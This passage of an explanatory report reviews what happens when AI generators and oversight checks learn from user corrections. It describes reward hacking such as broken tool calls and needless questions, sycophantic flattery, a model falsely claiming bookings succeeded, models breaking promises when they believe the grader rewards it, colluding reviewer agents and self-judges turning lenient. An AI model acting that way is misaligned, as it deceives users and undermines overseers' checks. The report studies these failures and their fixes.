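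Making the rule possible to follow was the quickest remedy that kept the memory intact. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs would fit, and planted faulty work for one agent to review. Across the three models, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. This suggests that a check that routinely approves work without evidence may still use the evidence once it is available.

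### Rewarding evidence instead

Luo and colleagues changed what a verdict earns in training, so that the reward depends on whether the log arrived.

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$, so the developer doesn't need to tune a penalty. With the log, a correct judgement earns more than an automatic rejection, which discourages the agent from rejecting everything. A simple program searches the messages for the log's text to decide whether it arrived, so neither agent can change the result by argument.

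They used these rewards to train a small set of added weights for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games. During play, the agents still received the old feedback, including the messages that their rejections were wrong. On ten task sequences kept out of training, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the agents' success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In games where the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving it, almost the same as before, so they had not simply become stricter.

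The trained agents also responded less to misleading feedback. After learning that a rejection was wrong, they wrote a reflection relaxing the rule in 32% of cases, down from 78%. They acted on these reflections in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. A trained agent paired with an untrained one kept to the rule almost as well, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

The result comes from one game with ten test sequences, and the game's rule is unusually well suited to a mechanical test. Luo and colleagues say the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. In the branch deletion example, a program could confirm that the check had received a list of unmerged branches before allowing the command, but it would be harder to confirm that the user meant the shared branches.

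### When people's standards move

People who supply corrections can change their minds about what is acceptable, sometimes because of the outputs they are grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who use language models at work and were asked to grade lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. The practitioners used a tool that writes automatic checks and keeps the ones that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

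Two participants began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the lists broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Other participants added requirements when they saw a new kind of bad output. Shankar and colleagues call both changes criteria drift. A check fitted to the later grades would pass lists that the same people had failed earlier, even though they read the lists and graded honestly each time.

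Some of this is learning, since the original rule may have been stricter than the job required. As one participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more answers, and doubt that criteria ever settle completely. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one of the later tools that build on this idea. It derives scoring rules from the outputs themselves, because people often can't state all their criteria in advance.

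But changing the standard from "all" to "most" also brought it closer to what the model already produced. With a worse model, the same people might have settled for "some". One way to tell whether they learned something or let their standard erode is to ask whether they would still choose the new standard after seeing a better model's outputs, and whether they would apply it to the cases they graded first.

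Psychologists have a more exact way to separate the two. They measure how well a person tells targets from non-targets with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of targets the person catches, $F$ is the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A separate measure, the criterion, captures how readily they flag anything at all. A reviewer who catches 84% of dangerous commands and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of about 2. If they later catch 50% and wrongly flag 2.3%, $d'$ is still about 2. They are no better at recognising danger and have only become more reluctant to object. If they instead catch 93% and wrongly flag 7%, $d'$ rises to about 3, which is real learning. A change in the criterion alone can still be a sensible choice if false blocks have become more costly, but somebody ought to make that choice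 deliberately.

Accurate feedback can move the criterion without improving $d'$. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Partway through, the share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20%. Participants who were told after each image whether they were right became less willing to call a cell abnormal, but got no better at telling abnormal cells from normal ones. The professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices'. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

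Lyu and colleagues suggest that when targets become rare, most of the errors people hear about are false alarms, so people try to make fewer of them. The agents in Shi and colleagues' game faced a similar pressure. If a better generator makes dangerous commands rarer, reviewers who learn how each case turned out may begin to approve a larger share of them. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin images, found that a criterion shaped by feedback on one batch of cases carried over into the next, so the effect could outlast the conditions that caused it.

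Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the opposite happened. Without feedback, people widened a category as its members became rare, for example by judging more neutral faces to be threatening. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, notes that if anyone knew for certain whether each document was genuine, they wouldn't need a person to check it. Reviewers of an agent's commands often lack reliable feedback for the same reason, so whether their standards tighten or loosen may depend on which mistakes happen to come to light.

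People are inconsistent, so a grade can change even when the grader's standard hasn't. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. Individual scores varied so much that only a change of at least about 4.4 points could be confidently attributed to a real change of mind. Despite its title, the study gives stronger evidence of noise than of drift in one direction.

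It also shows how easily a developer could mistake such movement for progress. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that, and the improvement disappeared once the comparison accounted for this rise. Practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people grading chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

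Re-running old cases can also show whether the check itself has changed. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an automated judge periodically re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Since the examples never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge, and the direction of the shift shows whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient. The method can't show whether the shift is an improvement. If people had good reason to change their standards after labelling the examples, a check that learned the new standards would appear to have drifted.

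### When a check becomes too strict

In some products, miss reports outnumber overrides. A chatbot's guardrail may refuse a request without offering a way to override it, and a user with a harmless question may leave. The developer is more likely to hear about harmful answers that the guardrail lets through, from complaints or news stories. In the toy model, $o$ is then close to zero and the check ends up blocking nearly every dangerous request. This result looks ideal only because the model doesn't count harmless requests.

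Training on misses teaches the check to block whatever those cases have in common, including harmless features. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined guardrails against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Some guardrails had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack because attackers often use them, and two well-known ones blocked a harmless sentence containing "ignore". These errors came from ordinary training data rather than users' reports, but a log of mostly misses would encourage the same shortcut.

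Tests made up only of attacks can hide the problem. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied attacks that had got past it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These figures don't show whether the new version also blocked more harmless commands.

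Developers can counter the shortcut by adding harmless examples that resemble the attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) did this with harmless prompts built around trigger words, using some for training and others for testing. Ming and colleagues describe a similar approach in Sangfor's retraining loop, which applies it to misses found in use. For each confirmed miss, the system generates paired harmful and harmless examples, uses the current guardrail to find the difficult ones, and concentrates training on those.

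## How a generator learns to avoid being corrected

Training a generator on corrections favours outputs that go uncorrected. These may be better outputs, outputs with faults that nobody finds, or outputs that please users so much that they don't complain.

A rough formula separates the possibilities. Let $q$ be the chance that an output is faulty, $n$ the chance that the user notices the fault, and $c$ the chance that a user who notices it makes a correction. Then

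$$P(\text{correction}) = q\,n\,c$$

Suppose that 20% of outputs are faulty, users notice half of the faults, and they correct half of those they notice. Users then correct 5% of outputs. Training could reduce this to 2.5% either by halving the fault rate or by making faults half as likely to be noticed. In the second case, there are as many faults as before, and the share of outputs with an unnoticed fault rises from 10% to 15%. Training tends to change whichever factor is easiest to change. A generator can also avoid corrections by attempting less, which this calculation leaves out.

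### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor has described both gains and failures from training its coding model, Composer, on a live product. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues explain that cycles as short as five hours let the model learn from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a habit after it has stopped helping.

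A/B tests reported in March 2026 compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. The measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Some of this is probably real improvement, since programmers tend to remove code that plainly doesn't work. But the first two measures can reflect only the faults that users noticed.

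The first failure involved tool calls, the instructions through which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Suppose success adds one point and failure subtracts one. A task with a 20% chance of success then scores −0.6 points on average, while a discarded attempt scores zero. Breaking the call therefore gives a better average score on any task that Composer would fail more than half the time. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

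The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking another question worse than editing, however many Composer had already asked. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward function. Without that change, the rate would have fallen steeply.

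In the branch deletion example, the generator should ask whether the user means the shared branches. If the user had already listed the branches by name, the same question would only delay the work. A reward that never penalises questions encourages the generator to ask in both cases.

### Which tricks users would notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users gives a model more to exploit, because every part of the system that turns behaviour into reward can contain a flaw. However, they argue that exploiting these flaws is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task simply gets a higher score, but real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. Cursor has since found that large numbers of simulated tasks can also produce unexpected reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing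 what the score was meant to measure.

Composer's failures only partly support the argument. A broken tool call may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown it. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints. A user who gets a sensible-sounding question has little reason to object, and never sees the edit Composer would have made instead.

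Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, users can notice that a program won't start, but they often won't find a security flaw, a test that the agent weakened so that it would pass, or code that hides an error message. Those edits can stay in the codebase for months, and a measure of surviving edits would count them as successes.

Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it doesn't in these cases. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with faults visible in the result, but it won't help with a branch the agent deleted along the way unless someone checks for it.

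### When users reward the trick

Users may also like behaviour that a developer would regard as cheating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

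| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user wasn't leaving. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

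The goodbyes probably explain only part of the 28%, since the chatbot also became more cheerful and gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Hearts were also rare, rising from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Han and colleagues identified the problem by reading the replies. Users' reactions didn't reveal it, because the version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts.

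Composer learned to ask more questions, while Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer. The symptoms of this problem depend on how the reward scores each behaviour, so there is no single symptom that developers can test for.

Han and colleagues' reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering these examples from the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores. Without it, training on hearts would have pushed the chatbot towards answering requests it should refuse.

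Meta's engineers found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of the social chat models they built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. It could also raise its accuracy by recognising the type of conversation, because some types attract more positive ratings whatever the quality of the reply. The engineers used predicted ratings only as one of several scores for choosing training examples, and decided against optimising the chat model directly for them.

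Another response is to use a reward model that predicts several user behaviours over different periods, as described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). A developer can then see when training raises one behaviour at the expense of the others, and adjust the reward. This works only for harm that eventually changes what users do.

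### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

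An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 10% of the weight in the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Changing the weight alone reverses the order once ratings have more than a third of it.

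OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It gives stronger evidence about testing. OpenAI's prepared evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model, but they relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI had just added the same kind of signal to the reward, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a problem with that signal.

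Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their unease and released the update. It later described this as the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This gives some support to Jackson and colleagues' argument, since two days of full use revealed a problem that the smaller tests had missed. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and the flattery was conspicuous, so a less obvious change in a less popular product could last much longer.

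OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users come to regret a flattering answer, but less when they never discover that the answer was wrong.

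### Lying about what users can't see

Researchers had produced more serious versions of the problem in simulation the previous year. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

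Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on harmful behaviour in a therapy-like setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

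In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested the effect of a small minority by making only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement of harmful habits, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem either. If 2% of conversations involve such users, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them.

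These experiments show what training can produce, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in real products. The simulated users were cruder than people, and their descriptions made the susceptible ones easy to identify, although the result also held when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. The simulated conversations lasted only two turns, so the ratings came before users could discover that there was no ticket, as a real traveller eventually would. Any developer who trains on immediate reactions has the same problem. A coding agent that falsely reports having backed up branches before deleting them could get a good rating at first and a complaint only when someone needs the backup.

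### Behaving well because the grader is watching

A generator can also learn about the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment, so an oversight check counts as a grader. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

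Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's intentions, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a behaviour and the developer opposed it. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If $f$ is the behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

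$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each subscript gives the behaviour that the party supposedly prefers. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that the developer shared it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. None of these versions had received safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

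| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have seen an improvement. The gap in honesty between the two beliefs also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

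Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew during training. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Training that specifically rewarded cheating had a larger effect. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. Similar training raised the gap in Kimi K2.5 only from 2 points to 15.

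The method has some weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please one particular party, the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 rewards also came from automatic graders, so the study doesn't show that users' corrections would have the same effect.

Correcting bad behaviour may not remove it. If a developer punishes an agent for deleting shared branches, the agent may learn to leave them alone, or it may learn only that this grader penalises such deletions. Both lessons earn the same reward in training, but an agent that has learned only the second may still delete shared branches when it believes that no one is checking or that the check now permits it.

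### Riggable learning

If corrections also retrain the reward, the generator can influence the standard it will later have to meet. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) considered an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, and worked out when the agent gains from influencing that function.

One example is a child choosing between two careers. The child will ask one parent, whose answer decides the career, and already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Success is easier for a banker, so banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1. The child therefore asks the mother. This isn't really learning, because the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

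Now suppose that asking the mother costs a point, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Choice | Points if judged as a banker | Points if judged as a doctor | Goal the child ends up with | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either goal, but the child still asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can shift the expected result of the learning in this way. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $h$ a complete history of its actions and observations, and $e(h)$ the average reward function that the process arrives at after $h$. The process is unriggable if

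$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy, and if this remains true from any point partway through a history. The agent can still gather information, but it can't expect to move the answer in a direction it prefers.

A riggable process can also make an agent avoid correction. In a simulated version of the example, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked, but the agent could take the banker's money without asking. The process treated the two careers as equally likely until the agent asked. The agent learned to take the money without asking, which gave it an apparent score of 4.9. Its score on the correct goal, doctor, was −0.1.

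An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player who is assigned a colour by coin toss and rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable, but the player makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

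A stronger condition rules this out: the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. One way to achieve this is to define the reward counterfactually. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope in an hour's time has an incentive to write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

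Approval requests are a riggable process. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often late in a session than early in one. If fatigue explains the difference, a generator could get more approvals by waiting until late in a session, and a reward model trained on those approvals would learn a looser standard. The counterfactual alternative would use the decision an alert reviewer would have made if they could see all the command's effects. A developer could approximate this by sending a random sample of commands to reviewers the generator can't choose or persuade.

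The theorem assumes an agent that plans ahead and understands how it learns. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training as rewarding the model for users' responses to its current work, not for changing the next version's reward. That weakens any incentive to rig later rounds, but it doesn't stop the generator from influencing the responses themselves, as the booking experiment showed. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change, because ruling out rigging entirely would require developers to settle in advance much of what they hope to learn from corrections.

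## What happens when the generator and the check learn together

Training a generator against a fixed check encourages the generator to exploit the check's errors. Retraining the check at the same time corrects these errors in some experiments, but in others both the generator and the check get worse. The outcome depends largely on where the check's new labels come from.

### Staleness, exploitation and rewriting

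If a developer trains a coding agent against a check that scores the risk of the agent's commands, the check can become less reliable in three ways.

A check becomes stale when the agent's commands change but the check doesn't. A stale check can allow harmful commands or block harmless ones, for instance because they are written in an unfamiliar style.

In exploitation, the check also stays the same, but its errors favour the agent. If the check underrates the risk of deletions inside a script, training rewards the agent for putting its deletions in scripts, even if the agent doesn't understand why this works.

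In rewriting, the check itself changes because it shares weights with the agent, so an update meant for the agent also alters the check's scores.

Li's method of re-scoring a fixed set of labelled cases helps tell these failures apart. The developer must keep those cases out of all training.

| Failure | Does the check change? | Accuracy on the fixed probe set | Errors on the generator's new outputs |
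|---|---|---|---|
| Staleness | No | Stays the same | Increase in either direction |
| Exploitation | No | Stays the same | Increase mostly in the generator's favour |
| Rewriting | Yes | Falls if the change is harmful | Increase, often towards approval |

A steady score on the probe set therefore rules out only serious rewriting. To detect staleness or exploitation, the developer needs independent labels for the generator's latest outputs.

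### Joint training with reference answers

An experiment in mathematics gives good reason to update both the generator and the check. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve maths problems, using a reward model that scored each solution against a reference answer. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 of training. Meanwhile, the reward rose almost to its maximum, which suggests that the generator had found ways to earn high scores for wrong answers. The generator's accuracy was 29.7% at the end of training, down from 54.6% at the start.

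The Cooper method updates the reward model at every training step. Each update uses a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, with the right one marked as preferred. With these updates, the generator reached 58.05% accuracy, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed close to 89.7%.

The generator writes the right solutions, and a rule-based program called Math-Verify selects them by comparing their final answers with the reference answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right (96%), but it recognised only 63% of all right solutions because it often can't parse answers in unusual formats. Another language model produces the wrong solution by altering the right one so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer no longer matches the reference. If this doesn't yield a valid pair, the reward model skips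 the problem.

So the reward model learns from an answer key that neither it nor the generator can change. A developer with such a key may hardly need a learned check, since training the generator directly on Math-Verify's verdicts reached 57.55%, only half a point below Cooper. The experiment is strong evidence that accurate new labels can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that joint training helps much beyond that.

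### Retraining the check in rounds

Many developers retrain the reward model between rounds of generator training instead of at every step. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests for overoptimisation under this schedule in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

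A large reward model with seven billion weights stood in for the human labellers. The reward models being trained were much smaller, most with 70 million weights. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model chose the better answer in each pair, and a small reward model learned from these choices. The generator then trained against the small model.

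In the first round, the large reward model's score for the generator turned negative once training had moved the generator far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive over the same distance. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the generator from its original version each round was also the safest option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's generator, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even though the reward model had new labels. A better check may therefore fail to remove behaviours that the generator learned under a worse one.

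These labels were also unusually good. The large model labelled every pair it received and applied the same standards throughout, and the generator never trained directly on the large model's scores.

### An image generator that judges itself

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied what happens when a model produces the labels for its own training. A unified visual generator can both create and interpret images, using some of the same weights for each task. After creating an image, it judges whether the image matches the prompt, and the strength of its "yes" becomes the reward. In self-verifier capture, this reward rises while independent measures of quality fall.

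Their main experiment compared four versions of a generator called Scale-RAE in a 2×2 design that varied the type of judge and the weights it used. A semantic judge assessed whether the image matched the prompt, while a denoising judge added noise to the image and measured how well the model could remove it. Either type could be shared, using the weights that training was changing, or frozen, using a copy of the original weights.

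All four versions trained the same parts of the generator, with five runs of 2,000 steps each. Any consistent difference between a shared and a frozen judge of the same type should therefore come from the changes to the judge. The denoising judge served as a control to test whether training on any self-assigned score would do the same damage.

Chen and Pan measured the results with GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain what the prompt specified. For the semantic judges, they also built a fixed probe set of 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image. The probe AUC is the probability that the judge scores the good image higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

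| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval score | Probe AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 points | 0.812 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 points | 0.630 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 points | not applicable |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 points | not applicable |

Freezing the semantic judge kept its probe AUC at 0.812, but the generator still lost 7.6 points by exploiting the judge's existing errors. With shared weights, the judge also deteriorated. Its AUC was lowest, at 0.585, on near misses, where the bad image almost matched the prompt.

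The difference between losing 7.6 and 9.4 points isn't enough by itself to establish rewriting, but Chen and Pan also measured how far the judge's scores in each run diverged from those of an outside panel of three separate image-scoring models. The scores diverged more in each of the five shared runs than in any frozen run, which would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

Chen and Pan prevented training from raising the reward by adjusting the judge directly, so the judge became more generous only as a side effect of improving the generator's reward. A developer can therefore weaken a check without intending to train it.

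After training, the images still looked good but matched their prompts less well. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck had become a van. Three people compared images from before and after training for 100 prompts, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they said the original model's image matched the prompt better in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge version and 74% of comparisons with the shared-judge version. They showed no clear preference on visual quality, so a reviewer looking only for ugly or distorted images could easily have missed the decline.

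### Refreshing the judge on its own labels

The frozen judge also became out of date. Chen and Pan measured the correlation between its ranking of the generator's current images and the outside panel's ranking, and found that it fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

They then tried refreshing the judge between five rounds of 2,000 steps, each time training it on the generator's latest images with its own verdicts as labels, then freezing it again. The correlation peaked at 0.50 after the first refresh but at only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. The refreshes added newer images, but the labels contained no new information about which ones were good.

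Wolf and colleagues also retrained their reward model in rounds on the generator's latest outputs, and their gap narrowed. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the source of the labels is the most obvious explanation for the opposite results.

### A locked judge and some outside scores

In Chen and Pan's repair, the judge changes with the generator for the first 250 steps, and then they lock a copy and use only that copy as the judge. After the lock, the outside panel also scores about one in 16 of the generator's images, and its scores replace the judge's on those images.

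The table shows how much the panel's average score changed during training. Chen and Pan treated a fall of more than 0.17 as a real decline.

| Judge | No outside scores | 1 in 16 images | 1 in 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −1.19 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| Locked after 250 steps | −0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |

Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra divergence that came from sharing weights, but quality still fell because the generator could exploit the locked copy. Outside scores reduced that problem and worked much better with a locked judge. Without the lock, even scoring a quarter of the images didn't prevent a decline.

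A common alternative is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Chen and Pan tried six strengths of this penalty with the shared judge, in 30 runs. The generator never both kept its quality and improved its own reward as much as it did in the repaired version. Weak penalties allowed exploitation, while strong ones prevented useful learning as well as exploitation. The faulty images were typical of what the original model might produce, so distance from that model didn't separate good changes from bad ones.

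On GenEval, the original generator scored 0.495, and training with only a locked judge lowered this to 0.449. Adding outside scores on one in 16 images raised it to 0.544. The complete method reached 0.602. It also had the judge score noisier versions of each image, and it chose which images to send to the panel, favouring those that the still-changing version of the judge rated much higher than the locked copy did. Using a separate vision-language model to score every image gave 0.560. The complete method also raised the score of a different generator, Show-o2, from 0.730 to 0.792.

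More outside scoring did not always improve results. When the panel scored every image and the generator trained on those scores alone, the panel's average score rose by 1.39, but the GenEval score reached only 0.515. The generator had probably begun to exploit the panel. Outside scores become a less reliable measure of quality once the generator trains on them, so the developer still needs a test like GenEval that is not used in training.

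### Language models that mark their own work

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote responses and then marked them against a checklist of requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. Its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the model comes to approve almost every item, whether or not the response satisfies it.

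They give two reasons. First, the model tends to overrate the kinds of response it finds easiest to write, because it has the same habits when writing and marking. Second, training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the marking more lenient, and nothing in the reward favours better responses.

They stabilised the model with examples whose correct labels they already knew, recent examples that it had labelled itself, and a penalty for approving items in failed responses, and it then reached 77.0%. A larger, separate model that stayed fixed was a better grader, and the generator it trained reached 85.0%. That run lasted 500 steps rather than 100, so the comparison is approximate.

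A model can improve for a while by marking its own answers, even when the judge shares weights with the generator. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school-level maths problems by asking it whether its own answers were correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key, and a frozen copy of the judge worked about as well as one that changed with the generator.

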